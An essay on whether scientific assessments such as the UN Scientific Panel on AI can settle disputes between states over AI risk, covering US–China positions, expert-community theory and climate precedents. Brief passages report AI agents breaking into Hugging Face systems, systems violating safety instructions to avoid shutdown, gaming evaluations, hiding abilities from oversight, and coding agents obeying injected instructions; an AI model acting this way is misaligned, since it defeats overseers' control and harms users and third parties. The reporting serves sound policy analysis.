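# Whether scientific evidence can settle disagreements between states about AI risk

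## What governments disagree about, and what would count as settling it

AI risk means the harms that artificial intelligence may do, from everyday fraud to people losing control of very capable systems. Many of these harms cross borders, so governments have tried to deal with some of them together, at summits, in talks between pairs of states and at the United Nations. They have also asked for scientific assessments, which are reports in which appointed experts sum up existing research for governments. There are now two recurring assessments of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which came out in January 2025 and February 2026. He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel on AI), a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. One hope for these assessments is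 that governments will find it easier to agree on what to do if they have the same facts.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals on their own, will follow their instructions. The report went to all 193 UN member states, according to The National. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, US President Donald Trump said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The same day, Chinese President Xi Jinping told him that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

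Trump also told the summit that AI has "some bad elements" which need careful management, and China is racing for the lead in AI just as the United States is. The two governments' disagreement is therefore harder to identify than it would be if one president simply believed the scientists and the other did not.

### The harms in dispute

Misuse means using an AI system to do harm on purpose. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London institute Chatham House, gives the examples of a small group that engineers a pathogen with AI's help and a coup that combines mass propaganda with faked recordings of national leaders. An accident is unintended, as when an AI system that runs a power grid fails and the failure spreads to whatever depends on the grid. The paper, which takes its categories from the 2025 edition of the International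 AI Safety Report, calls this "malfunction". It also includes systemic harms, which arise when whole societies depend on a few AI providers.

Loss of human control is the most contested item. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, in a September 2026 brief, used the term for cases where an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut it down. According to Bengio, in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), researchers had long named three conditions for it: a goal that departs from what people intended, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer, when AI agents being tested at the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel still declined either to predict a severe loss of control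 or to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

Military use is a different problem because governments want it. Evidence that terrorists could build a weapon with AI is bad news for every government, but evidence that AI picks targets faster is partly good news for military commanders. Some agreement is still possible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) compares his account with a vaguer Chinese one, which mentioned only human control of AI in general.

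### Facts, acceptable risk, distribution, authority

Governments may disagree about how likely an AI harm is and how bad it would be, which are questions of fact. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, took a position on these questions at the UN when he called existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or ruins its future for good, an "ideological fixation". The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, took the remark as a sign of the administration's scepticism about large-scale risks, and noted that other countries had repeatedly voiced concern about them. Kratsios put social equity and climate "catastrophism" on the same list, so he was probably making a political point too. But his remark also contains a factual claim, which research could in principle show to be right or wrong.

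Acceptable risk is the level of danger a government will bear for a given benefit, a value judgement that no measurement can supply. When Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, he granted that there is some danger and judged the benefit worth it. The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that the lack of global governance of AI poses an "enormous risk", as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The two men could have made these remarks while holding the same view of what the technology can do.

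Evidence can settle a dispute between two governments over acceptable risk only if it puts the probability of disaster outside the gap between their thresholds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each government tolerates a technology as long as the probability of disaster, multiplied by the loss, stays below the benefit. A government that counts the disaster as 50 times as bad as the benefit is good will accept any probability under 2%, while one that counts it as 200 times as bad will accept only a probability under 0.5%. If scientists establish to everybody's satisfaction that the probability is 1%, the two governments will agree on the fact and take opposite positions. At 5% both would choose restraint, and at 0.1% both would go ahead, without either changing its values. Nobody has an estimate nearly that precise for loss of control, and "no guarantee" is compatible with both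 5% and 0.1%.

Disagreements about distribution concern who bears the burden of restraint and who gets to keep a lead. After a summit with Xi in Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that "we're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the lead at a year or more. According to the UN panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and everybody else 10%. A worldwide limit on computing power would therefore hurt American firms far more than any others.

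Poorer states also have a distributional demand. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from a bloc of developing countries, asks for technology transfer, affordable financing and fair access to data. States can ask for these things without disputing any finding about danger. Political scientists use the term distributional conflict when parties disagree over who bears the burdens or gets the benefits of an agreement, rather than over the facts.

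States also disagree about who has the authority to decide. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. Its delegate called the panel and the UN forum where states are to discuss AI policy a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The General Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The panel had not yet written anything, so the United States cannot have been objecting to its findings. Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

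China's president, Xi Jinping, has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules, and Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai, as Dawn reported in *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

In practice, government statements mix these kinds of disagreement. Nextgov, in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), reported that the White House objects to giving international bodies authority over standards because rivals such as Russia and China could shape them. This objection is about authority, but it rests on a worry about distribution. One way to tell what kind of dispute it is is to ask what would change the speaker's mind. The dispute is about facts if a better experiment would be enough, but the experiment will make no difference if the speaker would give way only in a different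 forum or for a different share of the gains.

### Three strengths of settling

"Settling" a dispute can also mean three things. The weakest is acceptance, which means that governments accept the same finding. A stronger sense is that they adopt compatible policies, which may differ in detail but do not undo each other. The strongest is compliance, which means that they keep to those policies later, when doing so has become inconvenient.

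A government has accepted a finding when its own officials rely on it, or at least stop disputing it. Agreement among experts does not meet that standard. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the UN panel with Bengio, told reporters at the July launch that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place", according to a UN transcript. That is impressive for 40 people from 37 countries who had about six weeks to write. But the members serve in a personal capacity, and their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any government's views.

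Governments could all accept the panel's finding that nobody can guarantee control of advanced AI agents and still choose different policies. One might slow down. Another might fund control research and keep building. A third might try to reach the frontier first because it trusts itself more than its rivals, and a fourth, with no AI industry, might press for access before the leading countries restrict it. None of them would have misread the science. Each would have reached its policy by combining the finding with a premise about acceptable risk, distribution or authority.

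The panel leaves such premises out on purpose. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Bengio told the same briefing that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the panel's ability to supply evidence, and Ressa said that the restraint makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". They are probably right, but the panel therefore improves its chance of acceptance by not addressing the questions that governments would have to answer before their policies could be compatible.

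States can also adopt compatible policies without sharing beliefs. At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Around the same time, Trump said that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI work to China. Agreeing to a hotline requires little more than a shared wish to avoid surprises. The channel is also too new to provide much evidence about compliance, since its details were still undecided when the presidents met in Shenzhen.

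Compliance with earlier AI commitments has been poor. *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, 2026) calls enforcement of the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul "shaky at best" and notes that the commitments from the summit in India are voluntary. Evidence about AI risk has, if anything, grown since Seoul, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to explain the poor compliance.

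### Four explanations, and what each would lead one to expect

There are four main possible explanations for why governments with the same assessments keep taking opposed positions. The most useful way to distinguish them is by what should happen under each when new evidence arrives.

One possible explanation for the disagreement is missing or weak evidence. The *Foreign Policy* writer grants that interests and values play a part but thinks most commentators underrate plain confusion about what AI is. Some people use the word for chatbots and others for machines that surpass humans at everything. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect over decades, whereas Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a rapid transformation of nearly everything. Governments that listen to different experts could disagree sharply even if their interests don't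 conflict. They also face what the UN panel calls the evidence dilemma, in which acting early means relying on weak evidence but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. If this explanation is right, governments' positions should converge as the evidence improves, soonest on the harms with the best data, and among rivals as well as allies. If positions didn't move after strong new evidence, that would count heavily against it.

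Another is strategic interest, meaning what a state stands to gain or lose in power, security or wealth relative to others. Wilkinson and colleagues lean towards this explanation, although they concede that "allies and rivals disagree over basic facts". On their account, the United States has no incentive to bind its AI firms by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors with access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). CSIS reads China's enthusiasm for UN governance as an attempt to blunt the American lead. If such interests drive the dispute, new evidence should change a government's position only to the extent that it changes what that government stands to gain or lose. We would expect the leading state to resist common rules, the trailing state to ask for them, and both to reverse their positions if the lead changed hands,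 even if the science stayed the same. Some evidence might even make the dispute worse, since a finding that AI is becoming dangerously capable would also show how much the leader stands to gain.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. That forecast is hard to use as a test of what keeps governments from agreeing, because a crisis would also provide a great deal of new evidence. If governments signed a treaty a month after an AI disaster, people who blame weak evidence and people who blame strategic interest would both say it supported their view.

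Domestic politics is the third candidate. If positions follow elections, lobbies and party coalitions, they should shift when a government changes, even if the science doesn't, and new evidence should divide opinion along existing domestic lines. Wilkinson and colleagues report that industry pressure helped to push the European Union from safety towards "competitiveness", though they also cite fear of an American backlash, which is a foreign pressure. A small piece of evidence against this explanation comes from the scholar Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who told Global Times that the setbacks Trump's party suffered in the November 2026 midterm elections had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. But he said this about two weeks after the vote, and Global Times is owned by the Chinese state.

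The last possible cause is differing values. Chatham House argued in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) that national definitions of "safety" reflect political values. China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, while Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU shared an approach rooted in rights and democracy. If values are the cause, we should expect governments to accept new evidence fairly readily but still rank the dangers differently. We should also expect the disagreement to persist even between states that are not rivals, and to change slowly.

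That grouping of democracies did not last long. By February 2026 the United States was voting against the UN panel, while Canada and the EU welcomed it. Domestic politics probably explains this split better than values do, since a nation's values rarely change that much in nineteen months and the American government had changed in that time. Values may still explain much of the disagreement between China and the EU.

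If a government hears strong new evidence and does not change its position, that counts against weak evidence as the explanation, but it fits the other three explanations about equally well. To choose among those three, an observer has to see whether the government eventually changes its position after a change in who leads the race, after a change in who holds office, or not at all for a very long time.

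## How scientific assessments reach governments

Evidence can change a government's position only if it reaches officials who have some reason to act on it. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) thought that officials often don't understand a technical problem well enough to know what is in their state's interest, although many theories of international politics assume they do. He thought that whoever explains the problem to them therefore gets some say in what the state comes to want.

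### How experts gain influence

Haas called such experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. He regarded economists as a whole as a profession, but thought Keynesians could be an epistemic community because they also agree on what governments should do. He excluded lobbies because he expected members of an epistemic community, unlike interest groups, to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes.

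The process begins when officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, and whose outcome often depends on what other states do. More raw data won't help them much, because they lack an interpretation, meaning an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from each option. They don't always notice this. Haas thought it often takes a crisis to make them ask for help, although a scientific finding that makes the news can have the same effect.

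Experts then interpret the problem, which may change how a state sees its own interests. For example, a government that sees a chemical only as a profitable export may decide that a ban is in its interest once it learns that the chemical is destroying the ozone layer. Haas expected the change to last longer if the experts also gained posts in ministries and international secretariats, since their view of the problem would become part of how those offices work. Officials in one country influence officials in others, and policies become more alike. He thought this kind of cooperation could outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

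Haas granted that leaders sometimes listen only to experts whose advice suits them, and that they find it convenient to have experts to blame when a policy fails. But he argued that experts brought in for political reasons may still push policy towards goals that the leaders never had in mind. This is plausible, but a match between expert advice and policy proves little, because the leaders may have picked the experts to fit the policy. A better test, which Haas and his contributors tried to apply, is to compare countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and to follow the same country over time. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the later research had looked at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases are a poor way to find out how often experts fail.

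Haas also set limits to his theory. The distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and when experts split into camps, officials tend to settle the issue on political grounds. He drew part of this lesson from a study in the same special issue, on British and American plans for the economic order after the Second World War, where experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. He also did not claim that influential experts are necessarily right, since a community of experts could spread a mistaken belief in the same way.

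### Whether the theory fits AI

The uncertainty that starts Haas's process is present in the case of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites economic forecasts that range from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold. Shocks have also occurred, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

Agreement among experts is weaker. The group that best fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community is the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work on preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes them as an epistemic community that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to for solutions. It also attributes part of their growth to money that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed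 in 2022. They share a policy aim and a view of the danger, but they don't speak for everyone with relevant expertise. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio told reporters in July 2026 that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, while others expect exponential progress to continue. He said he sees no evidence of a plateau. He added that economists who disagree about AI usually have different expectations of where the technology is going. Haas expected politics to decide when experts are divided in roughly this way.

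The UN Scientific Panel on AI can carry the ideas of an epistemic community, in Haas's sense, to governments, but it is not such a community itself. Its members include computer scientists, economists, a philosopher and a journalist, and the General Assembly has told them not to prescribe policy, so they have no common policy aim as a panel.

Experts have had some success in getting into official institutions, even in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, described a significant shift over two years in how people in Chinese AI discuss safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about the subject in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then took part in the 2023 AI summit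 at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which made safety a respectable topic for policy. After the summit, a group with international connections built the association. This roughly follows the sequence Haas described, except that safety became only a possible priority for the Chinese government and still ranked below economic growth.

Independent advice can also be harder to get on AI than on subjects whose leading experts work in universities or public laboratories. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, by the UN panel's count, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel adds that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to understand changes in AI. An official who wants advice on the most advanced systems may therefore have to rely on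 people who get their information from the companies the official is thinking of regulating.

Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk* (2025) applies Haas's theory to the AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish found that the movement had many of the attributes of an epistemic community but did not achieve lasting influence in either country. The Biden administration was receptive to safety regulation at first, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate followed. The Chinese state supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts a role in its institutions, but it put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a strong expert community when its agenda conflicts with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

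He attributes this to great-power competition, and he may be right, but his comparison can't quite establish it. Political fragmentation and deregulatory pressure are largely domestic causes. The two countries were also rivals for much of the period and ended with the same result, so no case in the comparison shows what the experts would have achieved without the rivalry.

An older case points the other way. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that a community of American experts played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally in the middle of the Cold War. That community consisted of several factions with some common ground against shared opponents. Expert ideas can therefore sometimes spread despite rivalry between great powers and incomplete agreement among experts. However, arms control offered each superpower some protection from the other's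 weapons, and leaders in Washington and Beijing may find it harder to see what they would gain from restraint on AI.

### Three designs for an assessment

Governments can commission a scientific assessment rather than wait for experts to gain positions in ministries. The assessment's design affects both how good the science is and how easily a government can ignore it. The main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarized climate research for governments since 1988.

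| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and bodies that governments elect select them | Britain appointed the chair, who leads the writers; about 30 countries and some international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General |
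| Who approves the text | Experts write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and the writers | The panel |
| How often it appears | Every six to seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with shorter briefs in between |
| What it may recommend | No policies | No policies | No policies, and nothing on military AI |

The rule on recommendations is nearly the same for all three, so it can't explain much of the difference in how governments treat them. At the July briefing, an AFP journalist suggested that the rule is a mistake. She said the IPCC also concentrated on describing and explaining the science thirty years ago, but "it didn't work", and many of its experts have since started telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different things and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the wrangling over the IPCC's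 summary as an example. He added that scientists can still argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa do.

Government approval of the text matters more. Government delegates go through the IPCC's summary line by line until they all accept it, which takes a long time and can soften the wording. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily claim later that activists wrote it. The International AI Safety Report doesn't need government approval, and its writers decide the final text. That independence is valuable, but it also made it easy for the United States to decline to back the 2026 edition, since no American official had approved the text.

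In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke writes that any body between science and politics has to balance how much it involves governments. If governments are too involved, the science loses credibility, but if they are shut out completely, they may find the results irrelevant. Oweke took part in the negotiations over the UN panel on behalf of the G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to be able to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. The countries of the Global North strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel.

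Both positions are easy to defend on principle, and both probably also served the countries that held them. Rich countries have most of the leading laboratories and universities, so their view of AI will be well represented in the research that a panel reviews even if their governments have no formal role. A poor country with few AI researchers has less reason to trust that independent experts will notice its problems, and a formal role for its government is one of the few ways to make sure they do. Oweke negotiated for one side, but the public statements fit his account. When the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently put scientific independence first, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Iraq, speaking for the G77, stressed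 full inclusion of developing countries and warned other states not to mistake the group's flexibility in the talks for a retreat from its priorities.

The North largely got its way on independence from governments. Everyone agreed that the panel should also be independent of the big technology companies, although according to Oweke four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. States were also wary of the UN, whose agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke says that states did not want the UN's digital technology office to be the panel's only source of support. That office nevertheless coordinates the panel's secretariat now, though the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. The money and other help for the secretariat came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund.

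In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides how authors handle conflicts of interest and how reports get approved. States could not agree on equivalent rules for the AI panel, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's leadership to write the rules. This makes the panel faster and freer than the IPCC. But a government that dislikes a finding can object to the procedure behind it, which that government never agreed to, without addressing whether the finding is true.

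### The vote of 12 February 2026

In August 2025, the United States let the AI panel pass by consensus without asking for a vote, although it was willing to stand alone on a minor matter that same day. It requested a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against.

When the Assembly met less than six months later to appoint the 40 experts, the American delegate did ask for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations, she spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and strongly objected to the panel "as currently constituted". She called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and urged the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition" in this century.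 The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and 72 other member states not voting.

The states that supported the panel wanted different things from it. China's delegate urged it to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, a "core issue", and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Britain's delegate talked mainly about trust, and asked the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Ukraine supported creating the panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee. Its delegate said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

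The United States objected over the UN's mandate and American sovereignty, not over a finding, since the panel did not meet until March. A change of government can't explain the American shift either, because the Trump administration was in office for both decisions. The simplest reading is that the United States did not want a UN body to gain authority over a technology it regards as central to its competition with other powers.

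The vote leaves open whether evidence affects American policy. A government can reject a forum and still use what scientists say there, and two of the panel's members are American. Washington may also have expected findings that would strengthen the case for regulation and tried to weaken the panel in advance, in which case it would care a good deal about the evidence because it feared the effects. The words "as currently constituted" suggest that a different panel could have been acceptable. The vote is consistent with all of these explanations, so it would be more informative to see whether American officials later dispute particular findings, rely on them or ignore them.

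The 117 states that voted in favour also had no findings to judge. Their votes show that they wanted a panel, or at least did not want to side against one, but not whether they will accept its findings. Only Ukraine, which abstained, openly objected to the experts, and its concern was whom one of them might be working for.

### What the panel reported on risk and control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It warned that the gap between fast-improving AI capabilities and slower methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel gave several reasons for its finding that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading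 systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and they can produce misleading results. If a system can recognise and manipulate an evaluation, the result is weak evidence that the system is safe. The panel added that existing oversight methods don't reliably catch a system that hides its abilities or aims.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. Advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The best score on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known weaknesses in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. AI agents are also easy to attack. When attackers hid instructions in material that coding agents read, such as documentation, the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel is much less sure about biological and chemical weapons. It says that AI is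 lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

Every finding needed broad consensus among the panel's members to be included. At the launch, Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum that they all agree on. Her description is slightly stronger than the panel's own disclaimer, in which the panel claims broad agreement and says that no member has to endorse every point.

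The report is hard to dismiss as alarmist because experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran all worked on it under a consensus rule. But a consensus text will be least specific about severe and uncertain dangers, which are the subjects governments disagree about most. The report gives no numerical probability for a severe loss of control, for example. The rule probably tones down hopeful claims as well as frightening ones, so the truth is not necessarily worse than the report suggests.

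There are two other reasons to be cautious about relying on the agreement. First, Bengio leads both recurring assessments, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims about risk, so a government that hears the same warning from both bodies has not received two fully independent confirmations. Second, the panel cites only one paper for its statement that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The paper was published in 2015 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about loss of control. The statement may well be true, but an eleven-year-old paper can't show what methods exist in 2026. The citation does show that an idea from the AI safety community has reached the panel, as one would expect from Haas's theory.

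The panel took some positions on policy. It wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that coordinated international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. It started from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks of this scale, and it called a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between developers, states and scientists. These statements are mild by UN standards, but the United States disputes where AI governance should happen, and no experiment on AI systems could settle that question. An American official could accept everything in the report about control and still cite these passages as proof that the panel had exceeded its mandate.

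The resolution that created the panel also limits it to non-military AI, so its report doesn't assess autonomous weapons or any other military use. Governments that worry about falling behind a rival's armed forces will have to rely on their own intelligence services for evidence about military AI, which they are unlikely to share.

### The Geneva dialogue

The first official audience for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum where states discuss AI policy. The forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and delegates had five days to read the report beforehand. Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The report's web page has the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

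Bengio and Ressa met the General Assembly in New York on 19 June. Bengio recalled that member states asked many questions about the gap between countries with and without AI, the concentration of power, and sovereignty. These questions are mostly about distribution and authority, and they are reasonable for a country that can't build or inspect the systems it depends on. They also suggest that many governments came to the panel's work with their own concerns, and that loss of control was not necessarily the main one.

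The two largest AI powers had stated their positions before the report existed. According to the United Nations, the American delegate had objected in February to both the dialogue and the panel, while China's had asked the panel to put capacity-building first. Neither position was based on a claim about how dangerous AI is, so a report on the dangers gave neither government much reason to change its position. Five days was also too short to test fairly whether a shared report can bring governments closer together, since states may respond to a finding long after they first hear it.

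The format of the dialogue also made it hard to tell whether states accepted the panel's findings. IPCC delegates have to approve a summary or delay it, and either choice commits them to a position. States in Geneva did not have to approve the findings, so a delegate could praise the report without accepting any particular sentence in it.

The panel's next annual report is due before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel has promised to take the outcome of the Geneva meeting into account and said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. This partly meets the G77's request by giving governments some influence over what the panel studies, while the experts keep control of the conclusions.

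## What governments do with the science they receive

The UN panel's next report should contain more evidence than its first, but this may not reduce disagreement between governments. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004), who studies science policy, argued that more evidence often gives governments more to argue about. He looked at disputes over climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops. In many such disputes, governments had paid for research to end the argument, which instead grew.

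### Why more research can feed a dispute

Sarewitz thought that nature is so complicated that almost every side in a dispute can cite true findings in its support. He called this an "excess of objectivity", and he did not think that scientists were dishonest or that facts were a matter of opinion. Someone who wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions, for example, can cite climate models in which warming brings more extreme weather. An opponent can cite research which finds that losses from storms and floods have grown mainly because more people and property are in harm's way. Both findings may be correct, but the second is a reason to change where people build rather than to cut emissions.

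Governments could easily use the same report on AI to support opposite policies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but that Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel sensibly concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But a government that wants to slow AI down can cite the American finding, and one that doesn't can cite the Danish finding, without misquoting the report.

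Sarewitz thinks scientific disciplines make the problem worse because each tends to have its own sense of what matters. In 2001 two researchers reported that genes from modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A crop engineer dismissed the paper as worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studies how genes spread in the wild agreed that the methods had flaws but thought half the paper was well supported. Sarewitz could explain the split without supposing that anyone had taken money, because people who design plants look for the effects they intended, while ecologists look for unintended ones.

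He also thought that political conflict can create uncertainty, and his best example is Yucca Mountain, a proposed site for American nuclear waste. The danger there depends partly on how fast water seeps through the rock. Early estimates ranged from 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later work lowered them to between 0.1 and 1, where they stayed for more than a decade. At that rate the site met the safety standard. The Department of Energy, which was developing the site, had paid for this work. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department then drilled a tunnel and found traces of Cold War bomb tests in water 300 metres down, so some water had seeped that far in under 50 years. Seven outside experts settled on a range of 1 to 30 millimetres. In 2002 President George W. Bush let the project go forward anyway.

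This case is weaker evidence against the hope that research can settle disagreements than Sarewitz suggested. The narrow range was probably wrong, and uncertainty grew because research exposed the error. Another of his examples is now out of date. He pointed out that the official estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for more than two decades, despite much better models. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Research can therefore reduce uncertainty during a bitter controversy, although in this case it took about forty years.

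Sarewitz wanted politicians to argue about values first and bring in science afterwards. He proposed a "quiet period" in which anyone who made a scientific claim in a public debate would also have to declare their values and interests. His model was the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida. A later unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots were accepted. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count, and most Americans accepted the result because they accepted the procedure.

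Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, agreed with most of Sarewitz's criticism but thought his remedy contradicted it. If facts and values are as entangled as he claimed, his proposed quiet period can't separate them. They preferred that scientists openly discuss the assumptions behind their advice. Sarewitz's remedy also depends on an accepted procedure for settling conflicts of value, which is a bigger difficulty for disputes between states. The Supreme Court settled the disputed American presidential election of 2000, but the United States and China have no court or assembly whose ruling on AI both would accept, and the American government objects to the UN forum that comes closest.

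On the opposing view, scientific certainty narrows disputes. Haas expected experts to lose influence when they disagree, which implies that they constrain governments more when they agree. The conduct of tobacco and fossil fuel companies supports this view. When they faced regulation, they worked hard to persuade the public that the science was unsettled, which they would hardly have done if doubt were useless to them. Comparing how states treat findings that scientists are more and less sure of would help show which view is closer to the truth.

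### How states argue over climate findings

*The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) makes this comparison using records from the IPCC, whose member governments approve each summary line by line. The approval sessions matter because governments later quote the summaries. The United Arab Emirates, which presided over the December 2023 climate summit, claimed there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels. It could point to the IPCC's latest summary, which hardly mentioned a phase-out after countries that produce fossil fuels successfully lobbied to remove such references. China had proposed softer wording in its comments on the draft, and Saudi Arabia and India had wanted the phrase removed.

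Hai used a bulletin that reports on these sessions and names the countries that object to or defend a draft sentence. He collected 574 statements from six summaries that governments approved in 2013–14 and 2021–23. He then compared all 3,655 pairs of the 86 countries that had spoken up at least twice. For each statement, a pair scored 100 if the two countries took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides, and 0 if they didn't interact. Most pairs didn't interact on most statements, so the average score is only 0.07. The United States and Saudi Arabia, for example, agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22, so their average is −1.4.

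To find out what divided the countries, Hai estimated an ideal-point model, which political scientists use to place legislators on a left–right scale from their votes. Here the model places countries and draft sentences on one line. It assumes that a country will object to sentences far from its own position, defend those very close to it, and stay silent on those in between. Hai fixed Germany at 1 and Saudi Arabia at −1 to anchor the scale. Old industrial countries such as the United States came out near the German end, and large emerging emitters such as India near the Saudi end.

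He then compared these positions with each country's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2013 and its general voting alignment at the UN General Assembly from 2007 to 2013, a common measure of how far a government supports an international order led by the United States. UN alignment explained 48% of the variation in countries' positions on the science, and emissions explained 13%. The main dispute over climate science was therefore between large polluters in different political camps, and much less between polluters and countries such as Tuvalu that suffer from the pollution.

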